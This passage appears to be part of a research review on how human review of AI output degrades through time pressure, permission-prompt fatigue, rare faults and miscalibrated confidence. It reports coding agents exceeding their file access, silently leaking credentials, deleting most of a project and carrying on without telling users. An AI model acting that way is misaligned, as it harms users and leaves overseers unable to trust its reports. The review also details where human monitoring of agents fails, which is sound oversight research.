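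Part of the disagreement is about whether relying more on an aid is good or bad, which depends on how accurate the aid is. Someone who is right 70% of the time in a hurry does better by deferring to an aid that is right 95% of the time, but worse if the aid is right only 60% of the time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and did at least as well as it did.

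Another part of the explanation may be which answer people can give without spending more time. In a study by Cao and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and cutting the time for reconsidering usually reduced it. Weighing advice takes time, so someone who has none left will keep the answer they already have. If the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, as it was for the pathologists, accepting it takes no further work. This would explain why time pressure can either increase or reduce reliance on the AI, but no single experiment has tested the explanation across all these arrangements.

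The measure of reliance can also mislead. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and answered again with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs seen for two seconds and 14.8% of pairs seen for ten.

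That may not show greater deference, because a shorter look also made people's first answers worse. The reported averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. People therefore disagreed with the system more often after two seconds, and had more occasions to give way. In both conditions, they seem to have given way in a little under half of the disagreements.

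It is unclear whether people accepted more of the system's errors when they had less time. On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could hardly have detected one with only two such pairs in each condition. Seeing the verdict also made people more confident, raising the share of "definitely" answers from 34% to 44%. Their confidence was fairly similar after two seconds and after ten, although their first answers were less accurate after two.

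Unlike these experiments, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured the checking itself. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. After a glimpse of the whole image, they could see only the part under a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each bag they inspected. Some had five seconds per bag and others had ten. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a threat.

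With five seconds, people inspected bags without a weapon less fully and were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. The first effect appears in bags without a weapon because people normally stop searching when they find something, so they use up the time only when they find nothing. A reviewer who finds nothing approves the output. The aid did not make up for the lost time and on average made performance worse. The experiment directly supports the first link of the conjecture, although a five-second limit leaves people little choice about how much to inspect.

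### Fewer hours per patent

Laboratory experiments with time limits of seconds may reveal little about professionals who review for years and set their own pace within a working day. A study of patent examiners provides some evidence about such professionals, though it didn't involve AI. An examiner at the US Patent Office reads an application, searches for earlier inventions (the "prior art") and decides whether to grant a patent. The office sets the number of hours each application should take, and every promotion reduces it by roughly 10 to 15%. In the field of artificial intelligence, for example, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application, and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

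Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when the same person has less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Several features of the system help to separate the effect of time from other changes:

- Each examiner is compared with their own earlier record, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners drop out.
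- Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion does not bring easier cases.
- Promotions come after different numbers of years for different people, which separates them from experience.
- Examiners also get pay rises that leave their hours unchanged, and their grant rates do not climb with those.

Grant rates rose with every promotion. At GS-14, examiners granted patents 18.6 percentage points more often than they had at GS-7, or 10.3 points after a further adjustment for years of experience. The overall grant rate was 68%. Between promotions, grant rates eventually drifted down, perhaps because examiners were learning to find better grounds for rejection, then jumped at the next promotion, when examiners' review time was cut again.

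They also seem to have searched less. Frakes and Wasserman measured the share of the prior art listed in granted patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. That share averaged 55% and was 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after the adjustment for experience. The measure is crude because it leaves out rejected applications.

Obviousness rejections fell most after promotions, while rejections on other grounds roughly levelled out. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer because the examiner usually has to put several documents together, whereas a single earlier document describing the invention is enough to reject it as not new.

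The additional patents seem to have been weaker than average, rather than good ones that examiners had been too strict to grant before. Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7, although the foreign decisions are an imperfect standard.

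The main rival explanation is that examiners became careless as supervision loosened, since the last two promotions allow them to sign off more of their own decisions. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't change the formal rules on supervision, and carelessness would not obviously affect the most time-consuming kind of rejection more than the others. The data still cannot rule out that supervisors informally relax their checks as examiners are promoted.

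The study measured approvals and gave some evidence of their quality, but it did not measure confidence. How it applies to AI review depends on whether reviewers have to justify approving or rejecting. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can explain why not, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. Most of the errors seem to be wrongly granted patents. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that hurried examiners' rejections are no more likely to be appealed than others. A developer who approves any change they can't find fault with is in the same position as the examiner. If a team instead blocks whatever it has not verified, as many practitioners say they do with AI-written code, a shortage of time would cause delays and false rejections.

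*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) extends the patent finding to the review of AI output. Reviewers can be thorough only while the total time the outputs need is no more than the time they have. Beyond that point, they have to skip some outputs or review each one less thoroughly. Suppose a team reviews 100 outputs a day, 10 of which are wrong, and catches 40% of the errors, so it catches four and misses six. If the volume doubles and the detection rate falls to 25% because each output gets half the time, the team catches five and misses 15. Its managers see one more caught error a day and may conclude that little has changed.

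Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and its growth rates are assumed. Naito's claim that overloaded reviewers become more lenient is also generalised from a system in which the law itself favours approval.

### Faults that lie between two places

Even with more time, memory would limit a person reviewing a long output, because they have to keep earlier parts in mind while reading later ones. *Working memory*, the short-term store that holds material in use during a task, can hold only a few things at once.

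Suppose that in the discount-code change, the shopping basket file lets a customer enter several codes, while the payments file, 300 lines further down, is written to handle only one. Each file is sensible by itself. To see the fault, the reviewer has to remember what the first file allows when reading the second, and realise that it matters.

The number of such relations grows much faster than the output. Ten functions form 45 pairs, and 40 functions form 780. A reviewer who reads every function in order, and can compare each one only with the three before it, would compare 24 of the 45 pairs (53%) in a change with ten functions and 114 of the 780 (15%) in a change with 40. In both cases the reviewer would have read every line and could honestly report a complete review. Related parts are closer together in real code than in this example, and reviewers can scroll back, but only if something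 prompts them to.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues that fits this account. Reviewers with more working memory were better at finding faults spread over several places in the code, while working memory was only weakly related to finding other faults. This is a correlation, so another ability associated with working memory could be responsible.

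Research on medical software also suggests that the difficulty of checking an output affects review separately from workload. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera found that wrong advice from the software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. Researchers had mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, but Lyell and colleagues noted that it also occurs when people have only one task, and suggested that the complexity of verifying the output may be a cause. The code review experiment by Singh and colleagues is consistent with this, since reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

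### Longer changes, later files

Even a fault in one place can be harder to find in a long output, because people pay less attention as they go on. Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 participants to review a change of five files, each between 44 and 63 lines long. They planted one error in the first file and one in the last, and swapped those two files for some participants.

One error was in a function that calculates discounts. According to the comment above it, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When the file with this error came last, the odds that a reviewer found it were 64% lower than when the file came first. If half of reviewers would find the error when the file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last. The position of the other error, a missing command that made one case run on into the next, had no measurable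 effect. Participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last. The experiment shows that position can affect detection within about 250 lines of code, though evidently not for every error.

Reviewers give each file less attention when a change is larger. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file with a 30% chance of a comment in a five-file change would have about a 15% chance in a fifteen-file change.

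Comments are a poor measure of checking, since a reviewer may read a file carefully and have nothing to say. Rahman, Codabux and Roy therefore looked at whether each file was later part of a bug fix. They found that 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position were, a modest difference. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on code that already has problems. A later fix does not prove that the reviewer missed anything, because somebody may have introduced the bug after the review.

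The risk was lowest in pull requests with around ten files, and higher in very small and very large ones. Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context. Small pull requests could also be riskier because of the kinds of work people use them for, such as urgent repairs to fragile code. These data do not isolate AI-written changes, and an agent may divide its work among files differently from a person. Splitting an agent's long change into smaller ones would not necessarily make it safer to approve. If the basket file and the payments file end up in separate reviews, a reviewer may never see the two halves of the fault together.

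## What long runs of good output do to checking

A developer may answer hundreds of permission prompts from the same coding agent in a day, almost all of them harmless. After a long run of harmless requests, people tend to check less. They may have learned, correctly, that the AI seldom errs. They may also have missed some of its errors and so overestimate its reliability, or their attention may have drifted because there was almost nothing to find. An observer would see the same quicker approvals and fewer rejections in each case.

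### When a clean record justifies less checking

A reviewer who starts with a uniform prior and then sees *n* outputs, all of them right, should expect the next one to be wrong with probability

1/(*n* + 2).

The reviewer's estimate of the error rate is 50% before the first output, 7% after 12 good outputs and 1% after 98. The 3-minute check described earlier is worth the time only while the error rate is above 7.5%. This reviewer should therefore drop the check after 12 good outputs, and doing so would not be careless.

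The more damage an error would do, the longer the run has to be. If each error took 1,000 minutes to fix instead of 100, the break-even rate would be 0.75%, and the reviewer would need 132 good outputs before dropping the check. A dozen good formatting changes therefore don't justify approving an unchecked command that deletes files.

Reviewers can also stop checking too early because of luck. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the check is worth doing, but 28% of reviewers will find the first 12 outputs correct and stop. They then collect no more evidence, so they may never learn that they should have continued. A reviewer who finds an error early keeps checking and can correct an estimate of the error rate that is too high. Underestimates of the error rate therefore tend to last longer than overestimates.

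The formula assumes that the reviewer knows the outputs were right, but usually the reviewer knows only that the check found nothing. If an AI errs 10% of the time and each check catches 40% of errors, 61% of reviewers who check 12 outputs will find no errors. A reviewer who allows for missed errors should estimate the error rate at about 1/(*d*(*n* + 2)), where *d* is the detection rate. After 12 clean checks, this estimate is 18% instead of 7%, and it takes 32 clean checks to bring it below 7.5%.

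### Errors that never reach the record

Reviewers tend to remember the errors they miss as successes, which can lead them to miss more. If 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches one error in five, only 1% of outputs seem wrong. A reviewer who believes that record will check less and catch fewer errors, so the AI's record will look even better.

| Detection rate | Errors the reviewer sees, per 1,000 outputs | Errors the reviewer approves, per 1,000 outputs |
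|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 10% | 5 | 45 |
| 0% | 0 | 50 |

A drop in the reviewer's detection rate can hide a rise in the AI's error rate. If a new version makes errors in 10% of outputs instead of 5%, but the reviewer now catches only 10% of errors instead of 20%, the reviewer still sees errors in 1% of outputs.

Later reports of missed errors limit how far the rate of known errors can fall as checking declines. Suppose 5% of outputs contain errors and the reviewer later hears about a quarter of those they miss. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors then knows of errors in 2% of outputs, and one who has stopped checking still knows of errors in 1.25%.

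Users are far more likely to notice some faults than others. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Where a report made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once and 10% noticed later. The remaining 8% never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked passwords or keys, and security researchers reported those cases. The true share must be larger, since damage that nobody finds goes unreported. Users can't count on the agent to tell them either, since in 68% of the cases where its reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

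Security flaws in code can stay hidden for years, and as long as nobody exploits them, the developer will count the change that introduced them as one more success. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real coding sessions that developers chose to share from public projects. An automatic scanner found that "vibe coding", where people leave the writing to the agent, introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code people wrote alone, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

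The claim that reviewers move down the table in this way is an inference from the arithmetic. An experimenter could test it by planting errors, telling only half of the reviewers which ones they had missed, and comparing how much each half checks afterwards.

### Rare faults and wandering attention

Even a reviewer who has drawn no conclusions about the AI may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer or as the hours pass. When people watch for occasional faint signals, they detect fewer of them the longer they watch, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. A reviewer watching an agent's commands scroll past is in much the same position, unlike one reading a diff, which stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction for radiologists, who can look at an image for as long as they choose, whereas the signals in vigilance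 experiments are brief.

*Complacency* means monitoring a machine too little because it has worked well so far. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that it affects experts as well as novices, and that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A developer who starts an agent and turns to other work is in that situation, and people often use agents so that they can do other work.

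The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, which Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. People searched simulated baggage images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. It also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

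*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. It also reports that, at work, radiologists have missed up to 30% of targets and baggage screeners up to 95%. The workplace figures have no comparison with searches in which targets were common, so some targets may have been missed because the images were difficult rather than because targets were rare.

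*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the effect in a task closer to AI review: labelling data for AI systems that have to recognise rare events. In one of its studies, when 10% of items were positive, the typical labeller missed more than half of the positive items. When 90% were positive, labellers raised false alarms on more than half of the negative ones. Pooling several people's labels reduced most kinds of error but not these, presumably because most labellers shared them.

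When faults are rare, it can be sensible for a reviewer to miss a larger share of them. For example, an odd-looking line might be four times as common in wrong changes as in right ones. If half of all changes are wrong, a change with that line is 80% likely to be wrong, and the reviewer should reject it. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 4%, and rejecting every such change would mostly throw away good work.

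The total number of false approvals can also fall while the miss rate rises. At the rates in the original experiment, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs would approve 35 wrong ones if half were wrong, and three if 1% were. The danger is that reviewers will assume their old detection rate still holds. A reviewer who had learned that they missed only 7% of faults when half the outputs were wrong would expect less than one false approval in the 1% case, instead of three.

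Some of the effect, however, is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute the missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering. Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always answer "absent" get so quick at it that they sometimes answer before they have finished looking. The same may happen to reviewers of AI output, most of whom nearly always answer "approve".

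### Clicking "allow"

Permission prompts combine these conditions, since they come often, interrupt other work and rarely matter. In the experiment in which Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session, testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers to begin with. Even before a long run of prompts had built up, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands.

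Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), suggests the same. Its 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which took about 15 minutes. Some allowed or denied every action, some let the assistant decide which actions to ask about, and others first wrote standing rules for it. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped what the user wanted, though 18 decisions are hardly enough to tire anyone. The standing rules stopped fewer of these actions than the other two arrangements did. People had set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them.

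Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tested a different permission system, only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. That sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but respondents to the larger survey had good reason to overstate how careful they were.

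People check some requests more carefully than others. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected requests. This is the right way to use limited attention as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but often they do not. Zhong and colleagues describe a prompt to run a project's setup script, which seems routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

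People also don't seem to take more care in other ways when they give an agent more freedom. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy generally looked less closely at the requests they still received, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them closely. The survey gives reason to doubt that warnings alone will make people careful, though it is correlational and cannot show that warnings cause carelessness.

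Zhong and colleagues count the user's review among the causes in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files (a few reports involve both). Among cases where it is known whether the user could recover what was lost, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. One developer turned off an agent's protection against deleting files so that it could clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

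The numbers do not show that automatic approval causes such accidents. It was involved in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, and by Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks switched off. The two percentages cover different products and periods, and some of the reports describe weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone, but 28% is roughly what one would expect if automatic approval made no difference. Automatic approval could make no difference and still be unsafe, because asking people for approval adds little protection if they stop only 5 to 17% of dangerous commands.

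### Fatigue, trust or another way of supervising

Some people who stop answering approval prompts may be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of how people use its coding agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

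The interpretation is plausible, because a person can give up approvals and still audit afterwards, monitor in real time and steer, which Passi and Singh (2026) treat as separate practices in *The Oversight Fallacy*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, emphasising that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

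There are two reasons for caution about the rise in interruptions. First, many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Second, people who approve everything automatically have no prompts left to reject, so they can only stop the agent by interrupting it. If each turn contains five prompts and a user rejects 3% of prompts, independently of each other, the user will reject at least one prompt in 14% of turns. If that user switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9% of turns instead of 5%, they would be intervening less than before.

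SWE-chat offers a partial check from outside the company. Its users interrupted the same agent in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns. That rate did not rise over calendar time, but this doesn't show whether it changed as each user gained experience. Users asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts, and did so just as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. They were clearly paying attention, but they could correct only what they noticed, and code from sessions left to the agent still had almost four times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote alone.

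Fatigue, learned trust and a change of method would have different consequences in an experiment:

| If people check less because of … | After a rest | With an unfamiliar agent | When a dangerous action is planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | They catch more again | Little changes | They miss it more often late in a session |
| Learned trust | Little changes | They check more again | They miss it more often after a good record than after a recent failure |
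| A change of method | Little changes | Depends on the tools for watching it | They approve it but stop or undo it by another route |

The data so far fit more than one explanation. The drop from 17% to 5% within a session looks like fatigue, but the testers' other prompts were routine, so they may have learned to expect harmless ones. Starting from a uniform prior, seeing 50 harmless prompts lowers the estimated chance that the next one is harmful to below 2%. Giving some testers a break halfway through would help to separate fatigue from learning. The growth of automatic approval over hundreds of sessions is harder to explain by tiredness on the day, though irritation may build up. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals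 as a settled preference, since people may be tired, hurried or used to clicking.

People may also be right to trust an agent more as it improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Approval rates are less informative, because a rise could mean better requests or less attention. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for prompts from Anthropic's agent, and by August 2026 the company reported 97%, so the share rejected had more than halved.

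Measuring the share of harmful actions that people stop before the damage is done, whether at the prompt, by interrupting or in a later review, would settle most of this. If that share holds steady as users gain experience, they have changed their method, but if it falls, they have lost some of their protection, however often they interrupt. To estimate it, researchers would have to plant errors in ordinary work and track each one until somebody caught it or the session ended.

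### Does reviewing wear away the skill to review?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills needed to oversee it. People who leave work to an AI get less practice at finding evidence, considering alternatives and spotting what looks wrong, so they become least able to intervene in the rare and difficult cases where it matters most. In their account, this decline is slower and more lasting than fatigue, which passes with rest, or misplaced trust, which a bad surprise can shake. The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

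Their claim holds only if delegating a task weakens the skill to do it, people with less skill catch fewer of the AI's errors, and reviewing itself contributes to that loss of skill.

The evidence cited for loss of skill includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. It is relevant because the doctors were experienced professionals, but without random assignment, other changes over the same period could explain the result. In another cited study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. This may only mean that the brain does less when a machine does part of the writing, and it does not show that those people had become worse at judging an essay. A 1995 experiment on automation is more relevant because it concerns people who have to take over when a machine fails, but losing track of a situation while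 a machine handles it is different from losing a skill over months. The remaining evidence includes developers' own accounts and a doctor's blog post about giving up AI note-taking.

The link between skill and detecting errors has better support. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. However, the experiment compared different people, not the same people before and after they lost practice.

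The weakest part of the argument is the idea that reviewing itself makes people worse at oversight. Most of the evidence concerns people who do a task with AI, and none of the studies just described tracked how well people who approve or reject an AI's work detect its errors over time. Patent examiners are a mild counterexample, since they review for a living and eventually became stricter between promotions. But they also searched for the evidence themselves, which is the kind of practice Mitchell and colleagues fear an AI will take away. "Delegation degrades the overseer" would fit the evidence better than their slogan. The effects of delegating and reviewing would be hard to separate for a developer who both hands work to an agent and approves the result.

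Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that following an agent's plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a page of search results, and that agents are changing faster than anyone can study their effects. The first point is fair, but it suggests that oversight is difficult, not that people get worse at it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train the next model on those approvals, and the model's summaries become easier to skim and harder to question. They present this as a risk but do not measure it.

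Beginners may face a different problem, which is never acquiring the skill in the first place. An expert quoted by Scientific American (2026) expects that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well. An employer could test this forecast, along with the claim about experienced staff, by randomly assigning reviewers either to keep doing part of the work without AI or only to approve the AI's output. The employer would then plant equally difficult errors every few months. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the reviewers who only approve should catch fewer and fewer of these errors, even when they are rested and know that the AI has recently failed.

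## Whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy

The second link of the conjecture is that having few samples leads to overconfidence. To test it, researchers have to measure people's confidence as well as their decisions. Recchia and colleagues did so and found that online research made people more confident in wrong answers. Other researchers have since measured confidence in different tasks, with mixed results.

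### Average confidence and telling right from wrong

The simplest test of calibration compares a person's average confidence with the share of their judgments that are right. A *calibration curve* gives more detail by plotting the share that are right at each level of stated confidence.

Someone can pass the first test and still feel equally sure of right and wrong answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-monitoring in AI systems, draws on work by the cognitive scientists Fleming and Lau to distinguish *bias* from *sensitivity*. Bias concerns whether confidence is too high or too low overall, and sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose three reviewers each approve ten outputs, of which seven are right:

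| Reviewer | Confidence in the seven right outputs | Confidence in the three wrong outputs | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 20 points | 0.25 |
| C | 95% | 75% | 19 points | 0.17 |

For reviewer C, the Brier score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.75²)/10, or 0.17. C is almost as overconfident as B but has the best score of the three, because the Brier score depends on sensitivity as well as on how closely average confidence matches accuracy. If a colleague rechecked every approval made with less than 80% confidence, they would find all three of C's errors by rechecking only three outputs. They would have to recheck all ten of A's outputs and would find none of B's errors.

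Researchers often measure sensitivity with the AUC, the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for A and B, which is chance level, and 1 for C.

### Self-assessment after using AI

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone were right about 46% of the time. With a chatbot, they were right 71% of the time when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

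Some increase in confidence may have been reasonable, because by these figures using the chatbot improves overall accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Above that rate, even a person who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones could expect to do better with it. But confidence also rose on the questions where accuracy fell by 15 points, which indicates low sensitivity.

People may also overestimate how much AI has helped them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4.

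*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found the opposite error, underconfidence. Its 704 participants predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test, and on average they guessed too low. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their score by 0.93 questions and those who had used AI alone by 0.53, but the differences between the experiment's five groups were not statistically significant. People in both of these groups had some sense of which answers were right. The AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, where 0.5 is chance, and this difference was not significant either. Predicting a test score is a different task from rating work done with an AI's help, but the result shows that using AI does not always leave people overconfident.

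Explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although they knew the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their average confidence rating hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI answers against documents. Relevant passages and AI-written explanations both saved time and kept confidence high, but the explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers, so a reviewer's confidence would have been a poor guide to which aid worked.

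People can also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of simple tasks but used it on 47%. On the easier versions of the tasks, they predicted 20% but used it on 38%. This is another reason to be wary of surveys in which reviewers describe how carefully they check.

### Sure of the AI or sure of the check

A reviewer who approves an output with too much confidence may be overrating the AI, their own check, or both. In the earlier example, where the AI errs 10% of the time and a check catches 40% of errors, a reviewer whose check finds nothing should be about 94% sure the output is correct. A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate but thinks the check catches 80% of errors will be 98% sure. A reviewer who is realistic about the check but thinks the AI errs less than 4% of the time will also be 98% sure.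 The first reviewer needs to learn how many errors the check misses, and the second needs to learn the AI's true error rate.

Few studies have measured people's confidence in their own checking. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that on one problem, confidence in verification was 80.0% but accuracy was 47.8%. The comparison is weak evidence because the ability to check an answer differs from the ability to produce one, and the study was probably small. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), apparently from the same project, had 22 or 23 respondents per question. All said they could solve a simple problem themselves, but only 86.4% felt able to verify an AI's solution to it.

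Low trust in an AI does not guarantee that people will correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 Greek teachers regrade a student's work. Each teacher saw a checklist of which of the student's five answers were right and a grade of 5 out of 10 attributed to either a colleague or an AI. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made it too generous.

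When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Their own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade with the human label and 1.6 points with the AI label. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade and had a checklist that revealed the answer, they left much of the 3-point error uncorrected.

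Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers had rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. This makes it hard to explain why they deferred to its harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mainly to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent, but teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in the harsh case too. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been partly justifying decisions they had already made. The experiment did not measure how confident teachers were in their own grades.

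### Fact-checkers who overrode a confident AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) separates people's confidence in the AI from their confidence in their own information. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. They learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for every correct verdict, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning $20.

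The estimates came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without internet access. The researchers had calibrated them, so that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. They had told participants that the estimates were calibrated.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, and following it would have been no better than guessing, they were right 62% of the time. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone because they overrode it too often.

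Participants were also too sure of their verdicts. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The mismatch was greatest among people who said they had not used any outside source. The conjecture predicts this, since these people had the fewest external samples. But participants chose whether to look something up, and those who already felt sure may have seen no need to.

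Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance. Some reduction was sensible under the cost-of-checking model.

### Overconfidence or distrust?

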